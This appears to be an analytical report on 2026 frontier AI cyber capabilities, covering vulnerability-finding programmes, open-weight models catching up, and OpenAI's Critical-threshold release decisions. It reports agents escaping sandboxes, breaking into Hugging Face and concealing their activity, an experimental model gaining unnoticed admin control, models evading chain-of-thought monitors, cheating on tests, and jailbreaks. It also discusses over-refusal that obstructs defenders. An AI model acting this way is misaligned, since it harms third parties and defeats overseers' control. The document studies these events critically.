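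Firefox allows a cleaner comparison because both searches covered the same product. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. It had found less than a tenth as many in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The earlier search had presumably removed some of the easier flaws, which should have lowered the second count. However, Mozilla may have spent much more on the second search, and Anthropic's update doesn't include a budget for either.

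### Anthropic's scan of open-source software

Anthropic separately searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its published counts of confirmed, reported and patched flaws come from this search and exclude the 10,000 flaws the partners found.

By May 22, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 findings and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, including 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) that were high or critical. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

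The severity ratings were confirmed less often than in April, when contractors gave exactly the same severity as the model in 89% of 198 reports. In May, only 69% of the real flaws stayed in the top two severity levels, even though this measure still counted flaws that dropped from critical to high. The May projection could still be too high, because the checked reports, like those in April, may not have been a random sample.

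Maintainers judged the findings even more harshly. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security vendor VulnCheck about five months into the project, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainer rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity levels and maintainers put 51.3% there. Maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56% of Claude's serious ratings. They may sometimes underrate flaws in their own software, but they know best which parts of it an attacker can reach.

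Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the checked findings were real, because the ledger contained 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries and only 202 fixed ones. This argument is weak because a withdrawn entry can describe a real flaw. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company also withdraws an entry when somebody else already knew about the flaw, or when an edit to the report gives it a new hash.

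Garrity's other complaint is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws at the time, more than twice the number marked as fixed in the ledger. Separately, Anthropic admitted in November that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of its own findings. Removing the duplicates lowered three of the dashboard's totals.

*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post on the blog Schneier on Security, called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. It also rejected the common belief that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. Rejecting Mythos Preview's superiority is more plausible for finding flaws than for exploiting them, where it clearly led in May. The complaint about missing details has since become weaker, because by November the dashboard linked dozens of flaws to public records, including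 flaws in the OpenSSL cryptography library, the nginx web server and the PostgreSQL database.

### Why patching became the bottleneck

The May figures come from Anthropic's update and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself, which counts flaws found by all of Anthropic's Claude models (Anthropic, 2026).

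| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings, including unchecked ones | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over this period, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the flaws already reported, even if Anthropic reported no more.

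The true backlog is smaller than this suggests. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic doesn't always notice. Maintainers also decide not to fix some real bugs, for example because an attacker couldn't normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly, without an outside check, so some of those may be false alarms that need no patch.

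Finding a flaw is now quicker than the work that follows. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, reassess its severity, check that no fix exists and write a report that a maintainer can act on. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers through this process. Some of the remaining findings were duplicates, and Anthropic says many real bugs remain unreported because it lacks the capacity.

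The maintainer then has to design and release a fix. In May Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already struggling with large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Maintainers also have to check which reports are correct. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos Preview. Garrity says three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

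Companies that fix their own code can patch it much faster than open-source projects can. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched by November in Anthropic's entire search. The model can evidently help write patches quickly. Open-source projects are slower mainly because a stranger's report has to pass through several people before anyone changes the code.

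A released patch also protects only the people who install it, and attackers can use it to build an exploit against those who haven't. Anthropic therefore urged developers to make updates easier to install, and companies to test and install them sooner.

Waiting to report a flaw has risks too. Garrity found that somebody had already fixed 18 of the flaws listed in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. If other people can find the same flaws independently, attackers may be able to as well, especially once they have a similar model.

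### How soon open models followed

Anyone can download, run and modify an *open-weight* model. The developer of a *closed* model keeps the weights private and can monitor users, block requests or withdraw the model. A developer that releases the weights permanently loses those options, because nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded.

On June 2 Anthropic forecast that "many other AI companies" would have models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027), and warned that some might release them without adequate safeguards.

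The strongest open-weight model in June was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. AISI tested it on 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and found that it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On the same tasks, another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months before it.

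GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both did worse on long attacks. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of 32 steps and then stalled. On average, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had never been the best model for security work.

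AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 well but understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro trails on long attacks. AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, because it had made no special effort to improve their performance.

The open models were also much cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. But more attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was far from finishing this attack.

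The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, reached a similar conclusion. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, the centre rated the model's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6. It also tested GLM-5.2 against newer closed models with their external safeguards off:

| Model | ExploitBench | Difficult hacking puzzles |
|---|---|---|
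| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

The ExploitBench scores include partial credit. GLM-5.2 was much further behind Mythos Preview than behind Opus 4.6, and both institutes measured the gap to models from before the April jump. AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would soon match that jump.

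### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, two months after GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities, letting it practise in controlled environments. According to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributed the gains to further training. Z.ai said the model's security skills had improved faster than the company expected.

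My Big Plunge gives Z.ai's own scores. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, which covers a wider range of software, GLM-5.3 exploited 105 flaws with a two-hour budget, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. The gain on CyberGym, which requires only triggering a known flaw, was smaller, from 77.2% to 84.5%.

No one outside Z.ai had verified these figures when the company published them. But Z.ai's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 was only three points higher than CAISI's independent score, so Z.ai's score for GLM-5.3 is at least plausible. If that score is accurate, GLM-5.3 nearly matched the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview.

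Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the company wanted to run more security checks and strengthen the safeguards. Until the release, it limited the most sensitive security functions to selected partners and verified users. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work.

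Two weeks is a very short head start for defenders, because an open-source maintainer needs about that long to patch a single serious flaw. Z.ai also used its model for defense, and said that a project with Chinese security teams had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects after expert review. Only 53 were public when it announced the model. Reports of these flaws add to the work of open-source maintainers, some of whom are probably already dealing with reports from Anthropic.

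### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

On September 29, Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 and concluded that models like Mythos Preview had "now arrived". They found that simple attempts to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards worked 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests.

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference is too small to show which model is better. It also reports that GLM-5.3 took control of what a program does next in 4 of 100 tasks on a harder internal benchmark. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 had never done so on those tasks.

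Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session, the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that let a malicious web page read files on the visitor's computer. It also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers. Experts worked with the model, so these results don't show that it could have done the same alone, whereas OpenAI claims that Astra carried out its browser attack without human help.

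A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built an exploit from two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome. The work took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of a person's time, and cost $20.40. This result may matter more than the search for zero-days to someone attacking computers that lack the latest updates, because it shows how little a working exploit for a known flaw can cost. However, the 20 minutes of human help may have been important if the person was an expert.

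Anthropic is judging a competitor, and its own business depends on closed models. Evidence that a freely available rival is dangerous supports its argument for restricting access. OpenAI has the same interest, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open models with strong cyber skills three days after Z.ai's announcement. But Anthropic's comparison isn't wholly self-serving, because the company concedes that a competitor had matched Mythos Preview on an important test.

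Z.ai also benefits from a high estimate of its model's abilities, since it is trying to sell GLM-5.3 as a security tool. The two companies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their interests conflicted. CAISI has no product to sell, and Fasano and colleagues quote its September 17 assessment as calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. That puts GLM-5.3 above open models such as Kimi K3, which NIST had scored at 32%, but doesn't show that it had caught up with Mythos Preview.

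### Which skills had caught up

According to Baptista and Chen (2026), Z.ai reported the Mythos 5 scores below alongside its own. The other comparisons use results from Anthropic, AISI and ExploitGym's creators.

| Skill | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering known flaws (CyberGym) | GLM-5.3: 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Complete exploits in V8 (ExploitBench) | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 attempts |
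| Progress towards V8 exploits (ExploitBench) | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Exploits in varied software, two-hour budget (ExploitGym) | GLM-5.3: 105 | Mythos Preview: 157 |
| Long attack on a company network (The Last Ones) | GLM-5.2: about as far as Opus 4.5 | Mythos Preview: finished 3 of 10 attempts |

Open models had caught up in finding and triggering known flaws, although the CyberGym benchmark may be too close to saturation to show a gap. GLM-5.3 had also roughly matched Mythos Preview at exploiting V8, but was still well behind Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

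On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 exploited about two-thirds as many flaws as Mythos Preview and slightly fewer than GPT-5.5, which exploited 120. The comparison is rough because Z.ai adjusted its time budgets for the model's speed, but it suggests that GLM-5.3's strength in V8 didn't extend fully to other software. Z.ai had trained the model on security tasks, which may have helped with some kinds of task more than others.

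The evidence on long attacks comes from the older model, GLM-5.2, which failed on The Last Ones. That failure is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, given how much the newer model improved at exploitation in two months. There are also no published results for GLM-5.3 on unaided attacks against a fully protected browser or operating system, so the gap is least certain for the hardest skills.

For V8 exploits, the gap was a little over four months, from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on April 7 to Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 on August 14. That is at the short end of AISI's range, even though Mythos Preview had been far ahead of every earlier model on this test. Closed models had also improved. Within days of Z.ai releasing GLM-5.3's weights, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench.

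GLM-5.3 arrived less than three months after Anthropic's June forecast, well before the forecast window opened. The first open model with comparable exploit skills therefore came sooner than Anthropic had publicly allowed for. But the forecast was about many companies, so one open model from Z.ai doesn't settle whether it was right.

Project Glasswing therefore gave its first members a head start of about five months over anyone who could download and run GLM-5.3. Mozilla had already fixed its 271 Firefox flaws by May, and other companies that control their own code could also act quickly. Open-source projects made much less progress in that time. Around the time Z.ai released the weights, Anthropic's dashboard listed as patched only 421 of the flaws the company had reported to these projects.

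## How the results shape release decisions

Project Glasswing's members had a head start because Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview from everyone else. OpenAI makes such decisions under a written policy, and in 2026 it publicly explained several of them. Those explanations show which test results changed the company's judgement and how much the policy leaves to that judgement.

### OpenAI's two thresholds

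OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. Its purpose is to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. For cybersecurity, the April 2025 version sets them out as follows:

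| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove the bottlenecks that limit cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
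| Before release | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of misuse | The same duty, for a more dangerous model |
| During development | Security controls, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

A model is *misaligned* if it pursues something its developer and users don't want. A misaligned model that can break into other people's computers might do so without being asked.

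OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's top management can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the company's board oversees the decisions.

A model's rating depends heavily on terms the framework doesn't define. It doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", or how a "reasonably hardened" target, which counts towards High, differs from a "hardened" one, which counts towards Critical. OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.6-Cyber in August 2026 shows why this matters. OpenAI reported that the model had found two previously unknown flaws in V8 that together bypassed its sandbox. The model had also found a way for an untrusted app to gain higher privileges on a popular mobile operating system, and a way to execute code remotely in a popular database. A strict reader could call these zero-day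 exploits in several hardened critical systems, but OpenAI rated the model High rather than Critical in the same post.

The most likely reason is that OpenAI's researchers had been using the model to study selected software, so the results don't show what it could do without human help. But OpenAI said the reason was that the model had not improved enough over GPT-5.6 Sol.

There is a reasonable case for wording OpenAI's thresholds loosely. If OpenAI had tied them to particular test scores in April 2025, those tests would have gone out of date within about a year, as its puzzle tests did. A general description of dangerous abilities lasts longer, but it leaves OpenAI to decide when a model fits it.

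### How Sol stayed below Critical

OpenAI's ratings over seven months rested on changing kinds of evidence:

| Date (2026) | Model | Rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High | Passed the thresholds on three benchmarks |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Built no complete exploit chain against Chromium or Firefox |
| August 7 | GPT-6 Astra | "Cannot rule out" Critical | New internal tests and expert opinion |
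| August 10 | GPT-5.6-Cyber | High | Too little improvement over Sol |
| September 1 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Complete attacks on a browser and an operating system, plus benchmarks |

OpenAI warned in December 2025 that some upcoming models might reach High, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. When GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three benchmarks, the company applied the stricter rules but did not claim to have proved that the model met the definition of High.

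In June, good benchmark scores were no longer enough to raise the rating. OpenAI found that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third of the output tokens, but rated Sol below Critical because it couldn't complete a browser attack. OpenAI stated more broadly in the GPT-5.6 system card that Sol and a smaller model, Terra, had failed to carry out autonomous attacks on hardened targets from start to finish.

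OpenAI admitted that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. In February, it had treated such uncertainty as a reason to assume the higher rating for GPT-5.3-Codex. In June, it responded with stronger safeguards and a gradual release for Sol, without raising the model's rating. The difference is defensible because GPT-5.3-Codex had passed the relevant tests and Sol had failed one.

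Sol's safeguards include classifiers that check the model's output as it appears and can pause it while a larger model reviews the whole conversation. Flagged activity can also lead to a review of the user's account. OpenAI tested the safeguards by searching for *universal jailbreaks*, prompts that defeat them across many different requests. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, of computing on one standard AI chip.

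Besides the tests, the US government influenced the release. It asked OpenAI to begin with a small group of trusted partners and to tell officials who they were. OpenAI agreed but objected to making this the normal procedure, because it keeps the best tools from users, including security teams. General release followed in July.

### The Hugging Face incident

The GPT-5.6 system card also warned that the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. During a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that roughly 700 agents took part, communicated with one another and tried to conceal what they were doing.

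OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the evaluation. It later concluded from further tests that they would have prevented the break-in. Even if that is right, it is only partly reassuring, because the company has to keep testing new models without the safeguards.

OpenAI had already warned, in its framework's entry on High cyber capability, that a model able to get around sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. But the framework required safeguards against misalignment only for "large-scale internal deployment", and it is unclear whether that phrase covers an evaluation.

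The changes after July applied to training and testing as well as to ordinary use. OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved isolation, network controls and monitoring. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter rules, but held back certain larger runs of *reinforcement learning* for longer. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for its actions.

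OpenAI also began to monitor all tool use by Astra models inside the company and to alert people who can stop the work. New models must now pass alignment tests before staff can use them, and only a limited group gets access at first. OpenAI adopted these measures in response to an accident that the framework's cyber thresholds had not prevented, and they are more specific than anything in those thresholds.

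Models remained difficult to contain during testing. According to Yeni Şafak, an experimental version of Astra gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during internal testing, and staff did not notice immediately. Help Net Security reports that in later controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models escaped from isolated virtual machines and ran code on the computers hosting them. OpenAI used these findings to patch software and tighten its network restrictions. The escapes suggest that a sandbox alone is not enough to contain models that are good at finding its flaws.

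### How Astra became Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, cites evaluations of Astra from "the past few days" and a first conclusion, reached the night before, that the company could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security controls and stepped up testing of its safeguards.

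OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1. It cited Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, and its results on the rebuilt version of the benchmark with recent flaws. The expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system probably mattered most. In June, OpenAI said it was keeping Sol below Critical because Sol had failed to build such an attack, and Astra had now built one.

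OpenAI gave no benchmark score at which a model becomes Critical in cybersecurity, so readers have to rely on its judgment that the results "all together" amount to Critical. For biology, the Astra system card does give pass marks, such as 0.6 on one test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. OpenAI calls these marks preliminary, and they could be wrong, but readers can see whether a model has passed.

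Whether the public results fit the definition depends on which half OpenAI had in mind. The evidence for zero-day exploits in "many" critical systems is thin, consisting mainly of one unnamed browser, one unnamed operating system and two zero-days in V8. The other half covers new attacks devised from a broad goal, and Astra's browser attack fits it much better. However, OpenAI's paraphrase, "many well-protected systems", is closer to the zero-day half, which has less support.

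### A halt that OpenAI did not need to announce

The strictest rule in the framework's cyber section requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified Critical safeguards. Astra was the first real test of that rule.

OpenAI announced partial pauses but never a complete halt. On August 28 it restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra. Four days later it announced that Astra was Critical and concluded in the same post that the safeguards were good enough for release.

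This sequence may comply with the rule, which wouldn't require a halt if OpenAI had already specified a safeguards standard for Critical models by the time it reached the rating. Under the September post, the safeguards must stop malicious users from developing zero-day exploits for hardened critical systems or attacking hardened targets from start to finish, and must quickly contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. But the post doesn't give a measurable standard, such as how many hours a skilled team must spend on jailbreaks without success. OpenAI decides both when a model becomes Critical and when the safeguards are sufficient, so it can announce both on the same day without a halt.

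The rating still had consequences. OpenAI delayed parts of its flagship model's development and release for several weeks, a disadvantage in a competitive market. The framework seems to have contributed to the delays, but the Hugging Face incident also caused some of them, and it is hard to separate the two effects.

### The restricted release

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after saying that it couldn't rule out Critical. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in the Daybreak programme got access first, and that paying ChatGPT users and developers would follow within days. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*, the public version helps with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security flaws, but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits. Astra refuses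 a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

A second system watches for harmful actions that the user didn't authorise. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, the user may have to approve a flagged action before the model continues. When a developer's own software is running the model, a flagged action stops the task. OpenAI warned that the checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

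On the day of release, OpenAI disclosed a weakness in this monitoring. The monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over this text than Sol and was less likely to write incriminating things in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without being detected. Under the framework, the safeguards on a High or Critical model must hold up even if testers find that the model can undermine them.

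OpenAI replied that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on the model's written reasoning, a model that had become better at hiding its intentions would also receive fewer.

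This doubt applies less to the ExploitGym cheating test because it concerns what the models did. Sol often tried to attack nearby systems, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test in response to the Hugging Face incident, and a model that behaves well in that situation could still behave badly in one that nobody thought to simulate. On September 9, OpenAI added to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

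### GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6 Cyber also received a Critical rating in November. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that its predecessor was rated only High. OpenAI planned to extend access from the first selected customers to all of Daybreak Red over the following weeks. By default, requests through its developer interface must come from networks OpenAI has approved.

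A model that refuses few requests needs to stay reliably within the limits its user sets. In tests without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber exceeded those limits in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI reports no violations when GPT-6 Cyber had its safety instructions. Security teams run agents in large numbers, and if the 0.07% rate applied to independent runs in practice, a customer launching 1,000 of them would have about an even chance of at least one violation. The test was designed to provoke violations, so the rate in ordinary work could be lower.

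Twelve days later, OpenAI put two more Critical models on general sale, GPT-6.2 Astra for demanding professional work and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday use. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that Sol costs $2 per million input tokens, a quarter of Astra's price. Within eleven weeks, the Critical rating had spread from one flagship to an inexpensive general model.

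After AISI published its Zero Energy results, OpenAI pointed out that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits and that access to its cyber functions requires separate verification, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* therefore goes too far when it concludes that banks must assume attackers have the same tools as the banks' own security teams. It argues that OpenAI had restricted cyber capabilities as too risky in early November and then sold comparable ones to anybody two weeks later, which treats what a model can do without safeguards as if every customer could use it.

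PYMNTS is right that a lot now depends on those limits. The GPT-6.2 system card, as thezvi quotes it, reports that both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks in some tests, and that OpenAI responded by adjusting what they refuse. It also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The framework allows a model that reaches Critical to be sold to the public, but it makes the safety of the sale depend on safeguards, and some of those had become harder to maintain from one release to the next.

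### Anthropic's staged release

Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. In its April announcement, it justified the restriction by describing what the model could do, and did not cite a capability threshold. It wanted to release models of the same class eventually, once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

Anthropic planned to introduce those safeguards with an upcoming Claude Opus model that posed less risk. This order is sensible because a mistake in the safeguards does less damage when the model is weaker. It also gives the company time to see how people try to get past the safeguards.

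In June, Anthropic released its next generation as one underlying model under two names, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, with stricter safeguards on Fable 5. By October 6 it had expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access with less blocking. Six months earlier, Anthropic had itself chosen a small group of organisations to receive access. The expanded programme included Mythos 5.1, and Glasswing's existing members moved to a level called Specialized Access.

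OpenAI's threshold is written down, so critics can compare Astra's results with it and argue about what "many" and "hardened" mean. Anthropic's April announcement doesn't define a threshold, so an outsider couldn't use it to predict which later model the company would restrict, or what would have to change before it lifted a restriction.

The written rule didn't lead to the more cautious release, however. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing the Critical rating. Timing probably explains part of the difference. OpenAI had been building up its cyber safeguards since February, while Anthropic considered its own inadequate for Mythos Preview in April. Both companies could also release a restricted version of a model under another name, which made it easier to hold back the full version.

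### Defenders who cannot get in

Restrictions also affect defenders. A request to test whether a flaw is exploitable looks much the same from an attacker as from an engineer deciding which patch to install first. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

Even approved users had requests refused. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber in June as a tool for security work, but the company later found that the model completed only 57.3% of a set of advanced security requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less after researchers complained. Jared Atkinson, an early user at the security company SpecterOps, said the new model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to resolve in weeks of occasional effort. If other teams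 had similar experiences, the refusals were slowing their work.

In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledges that the limits on Astra will prevent some legitimate defensive work. Its researcher Fouad Matin argues that the same capabilities would make attackers more effective without proper safeguards.

Tiered access is a reasonable compromise because it lets developers consider who the user is as well as what the request says. OpenAI checks the identity of Daybreak applicants, monitors their accounts and makes them sign legal statements about how they will use the models. Since September, individual members have also needed a physical security key to log in. The key matters because a thief who stole an approved account would get a model that refuses few requests.

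But vetting favours organisations that can fill in the forms and already employ security staff. IBTimes Australia names Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco among GPT-6 Cyber's early users. A small water company or a volunteer who maintains a widely used library may need more help and be less able to apply.

Subsidies address part of this. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to reduce the cost of access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. When it announced GPT-6.2 Cyber on December 2, it also offered essential services up to $25 million in cloud credits. ETV Bharat reports that each eligible customer would get $50,000, so the full amount would cover 500 organisations. The credits pay for computing but don't provide staff to read the results.

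Project Glasswing had the same imbalance. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, or up to 25 times as much for finding flaws as for the people who had to deal with them. Credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, so this overstates the difference in what the company spent. But maintainers' time turned out to be scarcer than access to the model, and giving maintainers a larger share would probably have led to more patches.

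Restricting access is meant to give defenders time to patch, and GLM-5.3 limited that time to less than five months. Some of it is wasted if many defenders lack access. This favours admitting qualified defenders quickly, starting with those whose patches protect the most people, over general release or permanently limiting access to a small group.

### Companies that grade their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic judge how dangerous their own models are. Both also sell security products, so an alarming result serves as advertising to security teams looking for the strongest tool. IBTimes Australia notes that independent verification of GPT-6 Cyber's results was still limited when the model came out.

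A company can also gain from an understated rating. A lower rating means fewer duties under the framework, less delay and fewer refusals that annoy customers, so a reader can't correct for the bias by assuming that every claim is too high.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the more restrictive of two plausible ratings. Irregular had told OpenAI that the model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. OpenAI could have used that finding to justify a High rating, since "hardened" appears in both halves of the Critical definition, but it relied on its own tests instead. AISI later judged that its Zero Energy results supported Critical, which makes it unlikely that OpenAI had simply inflated the rating for publicity.

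AISI published those results three months after Astra went on sale, too late to influence the first release. The White House reviewed Astra before the release, in a voluntary process. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that officials had asked for no changes to the safety measures. Without a published assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether officials examined the safeguards closely and approved of them, or had too little information to judge them.

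Outside testers also work in a small industry. SpecterOps helped AISI build Zero Energy, and its technology chief praised GPT-5.6-Cyber in OpenAI's announcement. A machine checked whether the models had recovered the right value in Zero Energy, so this connection doesn't undermine the results. It would matter more if experts had to judge how impressive an attack was.

OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing its models' failures. It reported that Sol cheated frequently, that Astra could evade monitors and that GPT-6.2 had lost jailbreak resistance, none of which helps to sell the models. But OpenAI chose what to disclose, and it left out how many attempts failed in Astra's expert-led tests. Outsiders would need that number to judge how close the model was to the threshold.

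Rating a model too low is more dangerous than rating it too high, because the model could be released with weaker protection than it needs. Sol is the best available case for checking whether OpenAI made that mistake. OpenAI rated Sol below Critical after a browser test whose budget it never published. Sol's later failures on Irregular's hardest challenges and on Zero Energy support that rating, although neither evaluator was testing OpenAI's exact definition of Critical.
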